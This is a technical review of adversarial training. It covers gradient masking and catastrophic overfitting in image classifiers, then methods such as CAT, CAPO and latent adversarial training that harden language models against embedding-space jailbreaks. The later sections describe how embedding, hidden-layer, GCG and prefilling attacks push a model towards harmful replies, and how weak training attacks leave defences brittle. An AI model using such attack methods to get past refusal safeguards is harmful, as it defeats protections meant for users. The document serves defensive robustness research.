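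This attack needs only one gradient computation, like FGSM, and half of its movement is in a random direction. It still beat an attack with two gradient steps on the trained Inception v3, by 64.8% to 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. On Inception ResNet v2 the two-step attack did better (41.6% against 37.5%), so the masking there was milder.

Training made the Step-LL attack itself weaker when it used the trained network's gradients. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of images altered with an undefended Inception v3's gradients, but only 31.1% of images altered with the trained network's gradients. Ordinary overfitting would not explain this drop, because if the network had only memorised what Step-LL perturbations look like, they would still fool other networks as often.

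Network B is the exception that helps to explain the rest. It uses input dropout, which blanks out a random part of each image during training and so varies the attacks that the network sees. Without this layer, the same network showed strong masking. (Input dropout made little difference to the other digit networks.)

Tramèr and colleagues also tested this explanation using their ensemble adversarial training method, which takes some of its altered images from fixed, previously trained networks. If a model reaches the degenerate minimum by weakening its own attack, it should mask less when some of the attacks come from networks that its training cannot change. The loss ratio for Inception v3 rose from 7% to 13% or 18%, depending on how many networks supplied the attacks, and the two-step attack became stronger than the random-start one again. The resulting networks resisted transferred attacks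 better, but despite the reduced masking, white-box attacks with a random start or several steps broke them about as often as before.

Adding the random step to the inner attack did not solve the problem either. A digit classifier trained this way had over 90% accuracy against the randomised attack but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had already found that Inception v3, when trained on FGSM examples, was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on the originals.

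| Attack used for training and testing | Unaltered images | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

No competent attack can produce the results in the first row. An attack is always allowed to leave the image unaltered, so accuracy under the worst allowed change cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images.

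Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an altered image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation in one step, which makes the perturbation simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. Step-LL never uses the true label, and the second row shows no such gain. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

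He, Li and colleagues (2023) showed directly, in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, that a network can base its predictions on the perturbation. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label, ran FGSM as if this label were correct, and counted how often the network predicted it. With ten classes, an ordinary network should do so less than 10% of the time. They tested networks that had undergone catastrophic overfitting, which *Fast is better than free* (2020) defines as a sudden drop in PGD accuracy to zero during training. These networks predicted the random label up to about 40% of the time at a radius of 8 and over 90% at a radius of 16, where the image had almost no effect on the prediction.

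Much of the network's ability to defeat FGSM depended on one of the 64 channels in its first layer. Removing the channel with the most variable output cut FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images barely moved. In a larger network, the same test also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about ten percentage points. He and colleagues also found that small FGSM perturbations still fooled the network, and its confidence in the label used by the attack recovered only as the perturbation size approached the training radius.

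A model can still learn to defeat only its training attack when that attack does not use the true label. Na and colleagues trained a 110-layer network only on examples from Step-LL, which does not use the true label. Its accuracy was 92.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 86.0% under FGSM at a radius of 2 and 95.2% at a radius of 16. They attribute the higher accuracy at the larger radius to a reversal of the gradient, in which the FGSM direction leads back to lower loss past a certain distance, whichever label the training attack used. Tramèr and colleagues also used the predicted label instead of the true one in the FGSM attacks on their digit networks, and still found masking.

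Accuracy that rises under attack is therefore a sure sign of a broken test, but a test can also be broken when its result looks plausible. The Step-LL row in the table looks like that of a robust network. When Kurakin and colleagues ran an iterative version of Step-LL on a network trained in this way, its accuracy at a radius of 16 was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and found that it had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under seven-step PGD, compared with 4.1% under PGD for the same network without adversarial training. They add that training on FGSM examples can be reasonable at small radii, where the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to land near the points that PGD finds.

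### What the gradient means at a true maximum

Each training update follows the gradient of the loss at the altered input, and treats that input as fixed. This is legitimate if the input is the worst one. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example after a change δ, and φ(θ) for the worst-case loss:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta, \delta)$$

Danskin's theorem assumes that S is compact and that g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with θ and δ. If a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

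$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

Near the current parameters, the worst-case loss is practically the same function as the loss at δ*, the worst change to the input, so the two have the same slope. Training can therefore find δ*, hold it fixed, and update the model as if on ordinary data.

Even an exact maximum is not always enough. If several changes tie for worst, the rate at which φ changes in a direction h is the largest of the rates at the tied points:

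$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h^{\top} \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

Mądry and colleagues inferred that a step against the gradient at any one of these points lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). Simple arithmetic shows how such a step can fail. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two changes to an input tie for the highest loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of 0.1 against the first gradient moves the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). This lowers the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.1. A step of (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses by 0.1.

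*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the right direction depends on all the tied points. Latorre and colleagues therefore combine the gradients from several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this made robustness rise faster early in training, but ordinary PGD training still gave better results with a common type of network, and they say current theory can't explain why. In practice, ties seem to be a minor problem compared with an attack that misses the maximum by a wide margin.

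If the attack stops before it finds the worst-case input, the training loss understates the worst-case loss. The update is then correct only for the input the attack reached, which may be very different from the worst one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the attack's solution is far from optimal, and notes that people usually stop the attack early during training.

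Mądry and colleagues defend the use of local maxima by noting that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set S′ around it, so the theorem supports the update at least for an attacker confined to S′. This argument is weaker if points outside S′ have much higher loss. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the local maxima had very similar losses. That is good evidence for their own networks, but it does not carry over to a one-step attack, which may not reach a local maximum at all, or to networks like those trained with logit pairing, where only a few starting points led to an adversarial example.

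Training also does not need a near-perfect attack throughout. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data, and the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD alone. Good solutions to the inner problem mattered later in training.

### An attack that never sees the peak

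A loss with a single input dimension is enough to show how a long search can fail. Let the attacker choose a change d between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

$$L(d) = 1.1 + \sin(20\pi d)$$

The curve repeats every 0.1, rising to 2.1 and falling to 0.1. The first peak to the right of zero is at d = 0.025.

Suppose PGD starts at d = 0 and takes ten steps of 0.1. The slope at zero is 20π, so the attack moves right to d = 0.1. That step covers exactly one period, so the loss is still 1.1 and the slope is still 20π. The same happens at each step up to d = 1, so every point the attack visits has a loss of 1.1. Further steps change nothing, because the slope at d = 1 pushes the attack outwards and the projection puts it back at the edge.

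| Search | Highest loss found |
|---|---|
| Ten steps of 0.1 from d = 0 | 1.1 |
| A thousand steps of 0.1 from d = 0 | 1.1 |
| One step of 1 from d = 0 (FGSM) | 1.1 |
| One step of 0.025 from d = 0 | 2.1 |
| Ten steps of 0.01 from d = 0 | 2.05 |
| 20 uniform random points, no steps | above 2.0 with a probability of about 95% |

The last figure follows from the shape of the curve. The loss exceeds 2.0 wherever the sine exceeds 0.9, which happens over 14.4% of the range. The chance that 20 independent points all miss these regions is 0.856²⁰, or about 4.5%.

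Some standard checks would not catch the failure. The ten steps are long enough to reach the edge of the permitted range, and the slope is never zero. Wang and colleagues propose a measure of how well an attack has converged, which is zero at a local maximum:

$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x^k)\rVert_1 - \big\langle x^k - x^0,\; \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

Here x⁰ is the original input and xᵏ the altered one. On the sine curve, this equals 20π(1 − d) at the points the attack visits. It is 31.4 after five steps, which correctly indicates that the search is unfinished, and exactly zero after ten. The edge is a local maximum, because the loss falls as d moves inwards from 1, but the theorem then applies only to a set such as S′ = [0.95, 1], a fortieth of the permitted range.

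Suppose the model has a parameter a that sets the height of the waves in the same curve, so that the loss is 1.1 + a sin(20πd), with a currently equal to 1. At the true maximum, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is 1, so an update computed there would reduce a and flatten the waves. But the derivative is 0 at every point the attack visits, so training does not change a. If a rose to 5 for some other reason, the worst-case loss would increase to 6.1 while the training loss stayed at 1.1.

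Adding steps to an attack therefore cannot make up for a badly chosen step size or starting point. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the step size of the attack used in training affected the robustness of CIFAR-10 networks, while going from 10 to 40 steps made almost no difference once the steps were enough to reach the edge of the allowed perturbation region. He and colleagues trained with PGD at a radius of 16 and found that with step sizes of 12 or more, extra steps did not prevent robustness from collapsing.

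Random points do so well on the sine curve partly because it has only one dimension. If ten coordinates each had to land in a region covering 14.4% of their range, a random point would succeed about four times in a billion. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so practical attacks use random points as starting points for climbing.

The example proves that a gradient attack can miss a large maximum no matter how long it runs. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the curve and step size were chosen to fit each other and the curve didn't come from a trained network. Small changes remove the effect. With steps of 0.11 instead of 0.1, the attack reaches a loss of 2.05 on its second step. The results on one-step training show that image classifiers can learn a loss surface that defeats the attack used in their training, but language models have to be tested directly to see whether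 they do the same under embedding attacks.

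## When does robustness collapse in image models, and what prevents it?

Networks trained with FGSM, a one-step attack, can also resist PGD when the perturbation radius is small or the attack starts from a random point, but this robustness sometimes disappears abruptly later in training. Researchers can cause or prevent the collapse by changing the attack, the loss or the images, and these experiments are better evidence of its causes than the training curves are.

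### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter were looking for a cheaper form of adversarial training when they described catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Their inner attack starts from a random change η inside the perturbation set, takes one gradient step of size α, and projects the result back into the set:

$$\delta = \Pi_{S}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)^d$$

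where d is the number of pixel values. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, then attacked them with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts.

| Inner attack used in training | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
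| One step of 8, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

With a step of 10, one-step training matched the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which took about 83 hours to train on the same hardware. But most of the speedup came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same changes, PGD training took 69 minutes and gave a more robust network.

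Wong and colleagues also checked their method on small digit classifiers using exact verification. This accounts for every permitted change to an image, so masked gradients cannot affect the result. At a radius of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least in small networks at a small radius.

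The step of 16 failed despite the random start. A step that large moves every pixel value to the edge of the set or past it, wherever it starts, so projection always returns a corner, where every value has changed by the full 8. Plain FGSM also lands on corners. Wong and colleagues suspected that a network trained only on corners learns to resist only those points, and that training needs more varied changes.

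Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving every result to a corner. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD training, so variety was unnecessary. They attributed the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations, whose average squared length is

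$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 = d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right)$$

At a radius of 8, a step of 10 gives a typical change of about 7.1 per pixel value, while a step of 16 gives exactly 8, the same as plain FGSM. The gradient predicts the loss better over shorter distances, so a shorter step should be more reliable. Consistent with this, FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start did about as well as the random-start method (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping).

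### What happens during the collapse

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, followed one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8. Around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under FGSM jumped while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to zero. In a similar run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, PGD accuracy on test images dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack had been working well.

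Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli then restarted their run from epoch 12 and tested the network after each batch. For about 140 batches, longer steps in the FGSM direction did more damage than shorter ones, as expected. Over the next 250 or so, PGD accuracy fell to zero and steps of every length in the FGSM direction became ineffective. Short steps, about a fifth of the full length, became the most damaging only after that.

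Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli summarise an explanation of the collapse by Kim, Lee and Lee, in which training distorts the decision boundary so that the network resists full-sized perturbations but fails on smaller ones in the same direction. Many collapsed networks have this distortion, but in the batch-by-batch run it appeared after the robustness had gone, so it looks more like a later stage of the collapse than its cause.

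The collapse also does not depend on FGSM's fixed step length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained another network with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves just past it. PGD accuracy began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. The network had changed so that DeepFool produced perturbations that were too short to work, and longer steps still did more damage than shorter ones.

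Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found a brief warning before the collapse. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction, which is 1 when they coincide, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Accuracy against PGD then dropped within about 75 batches. Accuracy on unaltered images would not have revealed the collapse, because it rose from 73% to 80% across the 100 batches that contained the drop.

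Pan also compared the network's collapsed weights with their running average, which was still robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. In this degenerate minimum, no barrier in the training loss separates the robust network from the broken one, so minimizing that loss does little to restore robustness.

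### Why the one-step attack stops working

FGSM finds the exact worst permitted change if the gradient is constant throughout the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the gradient is to constant by averaging the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This average, which they call gradient alignment, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when robustness collapsed.

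They reproduced the collapse at a radius of 10 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small random noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the problem to particular filters in deep networks, although He and colleagues later found a single channel with a similar role.

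FGSM fails because the loss is no longer close to linear, but that doesn't explain why training makes the loss so curved. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, suggested that gradient entries close to zero are a cause. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry, so an entry that moves from slightly positive to slightly negative reverses the full change to that pixel value. If many entries flip together, the attack changes sharply between updates, which could cause a large change in the weights.

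In their runs, both the weights and the perturbations changed sharply in the epoch of the collapse. That could be an effect as well as a cause, so they also altered the attack by setting the smallest 35% of gradient entries to zero, which left those pixel values at their random starting points. This prevented the collapse at a radius of 8 and gave 47.6% accuracy under PGD. Shorter perturbations alone did not explain the gain, since a random-start attack with even shorter ones reached only 45.4%. Small entries may help make the collapse sudden, but it is less clear that they are its main cause, because a penalty on changes in gradient direction, described below, prevents the collapse without removing any entries.

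Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, changed the images instead. They added a faint pattern to each image that gave away its class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y, whose entries are each +1 or −1, and β is its strength. They did this at radii of 4 and 6, where FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 images did not collapse. When β was much smaller than the radius, the network did not use the pattern and robustness stayed about the same. When β was much larger, the network could classify robustly from the pattern alone. When β was close to the radius, PGD accuracy fell to zero.

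Their explanation is that a pattern of intermediate strength is easy to use but not reliable enough under attack, so the network has to combine it with the rest of the image. This makes the loss more curved, and eventually FGSM stops working. Training then no longer pushes the network to keep the harder features, so it relies on the pattern instead. As this predicts, accuracy on images without the pattern fell after the collapse in a run with a pattern strength of 8 and a radius of 6. Curvature rose at first under both FGSM and PGD training, but levelled off under PGD. It ended about 100 times higher in the FGSM-trained network.

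A second manipulation supports this account. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two. Curvature stayed low, and no combination of radius and pattern strength they tried caused a collapse.

This is the best causal evidence of the three, but it comes from artificial patterns. It shows that features in the data can cause a collapse, but not that they cause every collapse on natural images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues provide some evidence from natural images by filtering fine detail out of CIFAR-10. With the filter, FGSM training at a radius of 8 gave 47.0% accuracy under PGD instead of 0.0%, but at a radius of 16 the filter did not help.

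Later work also links the collapse to a change in what the network relies on. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that collapsed networks lose almost all the features they had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares FGSM perturbations to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network give a particular answer whatever else the input contains. The comparison fits the earlier finding that collapsed networks can identify the label from the perturbation.

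### Remedies and their limits

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned gradient alignment into a penalty called GradAlign and added it to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

where η is a random point in the perturbation set and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows as the two gradients point in more different directions, whatever their sizes. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 PGD steps with ten restarts. Each network trained and faced attacks at the same radius, without early stopping.

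| Training method | Radius 8 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign did not collapse at any radius up to 32, the largest tested. At that radius, however, accuracy was only 23.1% on unaltered images and 12.9% under attack, and guessing gives 10%, so the model had little robustness even without collapsing. The penalty weight λ also has to be large enough, because some runs with a small λ still collapsed at a radius of 16.

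GradAlign's training time limits its appeal. Golgooni and colleagues timed 30 epochs at 23 minutes for FGSM with a random start, 34 for two-step PGD, 88 for GradAlign and 124 for ten-step PGD. At a radius of 8, two-step PGD is faster than GradAlign and slightly more robust. GradAlign is more useful at radii where two-step training becomes unreliable.

A random start raises the perturbation radius at which FGSM training collapses, but does not prevent the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6 and the random-start version up to 9, with 0% accuracy at 10. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who trained for longer with a different learning-rate schedule, found limits of 5 for plain FGSM and 8 with a random start. They raised the random-start limit to 11 by leaving out the projection after the gradient step.

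These limits do not carry over to other data. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with plain FGSM kept 20.6% accuracy at a radius of 6, while adding a random start reduced it to 0.1%. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, but the result shows that a random start is not always safer.

*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which draws noise from a larger range and treats it as part of the training image instead of part of the attack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that this prevents collapse even though it makes the perturbations larger, so small perturbations cannot be the only reason noise helps. There is no single radius at which N-FGSM fails. On the images with planted patterns, both N-FGSM and GradAlign needed stronger settings at a radius of 6 for some pattern strengths.

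Golgooni and colleagues' method of removing small gradient entries adds almost no training time. But on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it needed to remove 70% of the entries, and robustness still declined late in training. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16, they responded to a collapse by resuming from an earlier checkpoint and removing a larger share of entries, but their best network reached only 19.3% accuracy under PGD.

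Kim, Lee and Lee's remedy is to try several lengths along the FGSM direction and train on the shortest one that fools the network. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that this method could benefit from larger training radii, unlike FGSM (with or without a random start), but that it produced less robust networks than the paper's own method.

### Stopping before the collapse

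With early stopping, the collapse may still happen, but the network saved before it is the one used. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. This works at any radius where the network becomes robust before it collapses, but training may end too soon. At a radius of 16, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 22.2% robust accuracy by training with random-start FGSM and early stopping, compared with 30.7% by training with ten-step PGD.

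The monitoring attack must also be strong enough to reveal the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of size 2 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was succeeding against the network. Even ordinary multi-step PGD can miss the collapse. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues planted patterns in ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, PGD found almost no adversarial examples after the collapse, but the AutoAttack package found them.

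Pan proposed resetting the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. A new one-step method with this reset reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, though Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

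The timing of the reset was critical. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6%. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, after the average had also deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.9%. The reset did not prevent plain FGSM training from collapsing, as its average eventually lost robustness too. One collapsed run of the new method kept high PGD accuracy on the held-out images while losing robustness on the test set, so the monitor would not have detected the collapse.

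Other recent one-step methods also do well at a radius of 8. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm that limits the training perturbation. Its method reached 49.6% under AutoAttack with a noisy start and a term that keeps predictions consistent. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan co-wrote, makes such results easier to compare by using a common protocol. However, the protocol selects the best checkpoint using PGD, so a run that later collapsed can still get a respectable score. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% in Pan's table of the benchmark's results.

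Certified training avoids the problem by minimising a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a network cannot lower the training loss by making an attack fail. If the loss consists only of this bound, this kind of collapse does not occur at any radius. But the bound may be too loose to train an accurate network. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that certified defences had scaled to reasonably large networks, but that their guarantees were still weaker than the measured robustness from adversarial training.

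### Two steps and ten steps

Two-step training can also collapse. At a radius of 16, the 9.9% in the table averages five runs with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so some runs kept much more robustness than others. The same happened on SVHN at a radius of 12, where accuracy averaged 14.3% with a standard deviation of 13 points. Adding GradAlign raised that average to 31.3% and made the runs consistent.

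Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step training was stable at a radius of 8. They note that earlier researchers had seen two-step training collapse, and suggest that their own learning-rate schedule may have acted as a form of early stopping. A stable two-step run may therefore be weak evidence of what would happen with longer training.

Their ten-step training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of 16 or on SVHN up to 12. Each step was a fifth of the radius, so the attack could follow the gradient as it changed. More steps alone do not prevent collapse, since He and colleagues saw it happen with large PGD steps. Recomputing the gradient often enough to follow the curvature of the loss seems to protect the network.

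### Conditions that favour collapse

The image experiments suggest checking for these conditions in other models:

- The inner attack takes one or two steps, each covering a large part of the radius. More steps help less if each step is still too long to follow the changes in the gradient.
- The radius is large compared with the region in which the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM failed above a radius of 5 or 6, and two-step PGD became unreliable by 16, but the limits depend on the data and the training settings.
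- The attack always lands at the edge of the perturbation set, with little noise and no penalty on curvature. This alone is not enough, since PGD training restricted to corners remained robust.
- The training data contain features that are easy to learn but only partly survive the attack, so the model has to combine them with harder ones.
- Many training examples have large gradients. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) sorted CIFAR-10 images by gradient size and found that, as the step size increased, networks trained on the large-gradient groups collapsed first.
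- Training continues for a long time after the model first becomes robust, especially if nobody tests it with a stronger attack along the way.

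## How are language models trained against embedding attacks, and how strong are those attacks?

Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training (CAT) runs a short embedding attack before every update of a language model. Latent adversarial training attacks the model's hidden layers. Both methods take little compute because their attacks are short, but as with few-step training on images, the trained models may resist only weak attacks.

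### One update of CAT

Each harmful training example has a request x, a harmful reply ŷ that complies with it, and a refusal y. The requests come from HarmBench, a collection of harmful tasks for attacking and training language models. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that".

The attack comes first, taking ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the prompt's tokens to make ŷ more likely. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the sum of three losses:

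$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\underbrace{-\alpha_t\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\alpha_a\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x_u,y_u)}\Big[\underbrace{-\alpha_u\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}\Big]$$

Here δ is the change the attack found, and f is the probability the model gives to a reply. The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely on the changed prompt, and the away loss falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The utility loss uses ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) with no attack. It has a weight of 1, while the other two losses have a weight of 0.5 each, and there are seven ordinary conversations for every harmful example. The designers of an earlier method found that without a utility term, a model can learn to refuse everything.

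The away loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. In early experiments this loss tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs, usually −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss. Once a loss falls below its cut-off, its gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its usual size.

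When the attack clearly fails on a prompt, the model learns almost nothing more from it. This is sensible if the attack is strong, since the model already refuses. But a weak attack may miss nearby versions of the prompt in embedding space that still produce harmful responses, and the model then gets little training against them.

The attack also searches only for the change that makes ŷ most likely, which is the worst case for the away loss but not necessarily for the toward loss. It could miss a change that makes the model give some other harmful reply. Engstrom and colleagues had made a similar criticism of adversarial logit pairing. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest a second attack that makes the refusal less likely, but leave it for future work and note that separate attacks for the two losses would take more computation.

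### CAPO

Their second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts a way of training a model to prefer one reply to another, and compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, θ₀:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

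The quantity h measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal over the harmful reply under attack than the original model did without an attack. Training pushes h towards a fixed target set by β. When β is 0.25, the target is 2, so training aims to multiply the original odds of the refusal against the harmful reply by e², or about 7.4. The loss also rises if h overshoots the target, which keeps the model close to the original and makes blanket refusal less likely.

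The target is relative to the original model, so meeting it does not guarantee a refusal. If the original model gave the harmful reply 100 times the probability of the refusal, a model that exactly met the target would still give it about 13.5 times the probability under attack.

The frozen copy always sees the unchanged prompt. Training became unstable when Xhonneux and colleagues gave it the attacked prompt instead.

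### Moving the attack into the hidden layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into two parts. The first, f, turns the input into hidden activations, and the second, g, turns these into an output. The attack adds its change between them:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

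They do not expect real attackers to have access to the hidden layers. They reason that hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than inputs do, so an attack there may trigger a failure without anyone having to find the text that causes it. They attacked the fourth of Llama-2-7b-chat's 32 layers.

Some hidden activations cannot result from any input, so the model may learn to resist attacks that nobody could carry out. Casper and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping each changed activation between the lowest and highest values in the unattacked batch. They also found the radius hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it.

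Their experiments include a control that trains with random changes of the same size as the attack's. On ImageNet photographs, latent adversarial training gave better combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness than this control did, so the gradient steps contributed more than noise would. However, an attack can be more effective than random changes and still miss the worst change by a wide margin.

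This version is untargeted, which means that the attack only tries to make the correct output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a specific harmful reply to aim for:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(\hat y\mid f(x)+\delta)-\log\big(1-P(y\mid f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

The second term makes the attack also push against the refusal, unlike CAT's attack. The training loss is the same expression with the two replies swapped, plus a term that preserves ordinary behaviour. The term that pushes the model away from the harmful reply, −log(1 − P(ŷ)), reaches its minimum of zero when that reply has zero probability, so it cannot keep falling like the one in CAT. But Xhonneux and colleagues had also tried this form, and could not find a setting that made the model robust and kept it at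 all useful.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B against attacks on its embeddings and four hidden layers (8, 16, 24 and 30). Each hidden layer had its own radius, and the attack changed only the prompt positions. On Llama 3 8B, they compared training against this attack with training against an untargeted version. The resulting models were similarly robust to some attacks, but the one trained against the untargeted version was much less robust to GCG, the gradient-guided search through text, and to prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

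### What the attacks cost

CAT was designed to replace R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), an earlier method that uses GCG as its inner attack. The table follows the accounting of Xhonneux and colleagues. A pass is one run through the model, forward to compute an output or backward to compute a gradient.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one prompt | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
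| Attacked prompts per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update on one GPU | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline figure of a 299-fold reduction in computation is for CAPO. The totals for CAT give a reduction of about 708-fold, partly because the CAT run attacked about a tenth as many prompts as R2D2 (6,240 against 64,000). For a single prompt, the embedding attack reduces computation by a factor of 128.5.

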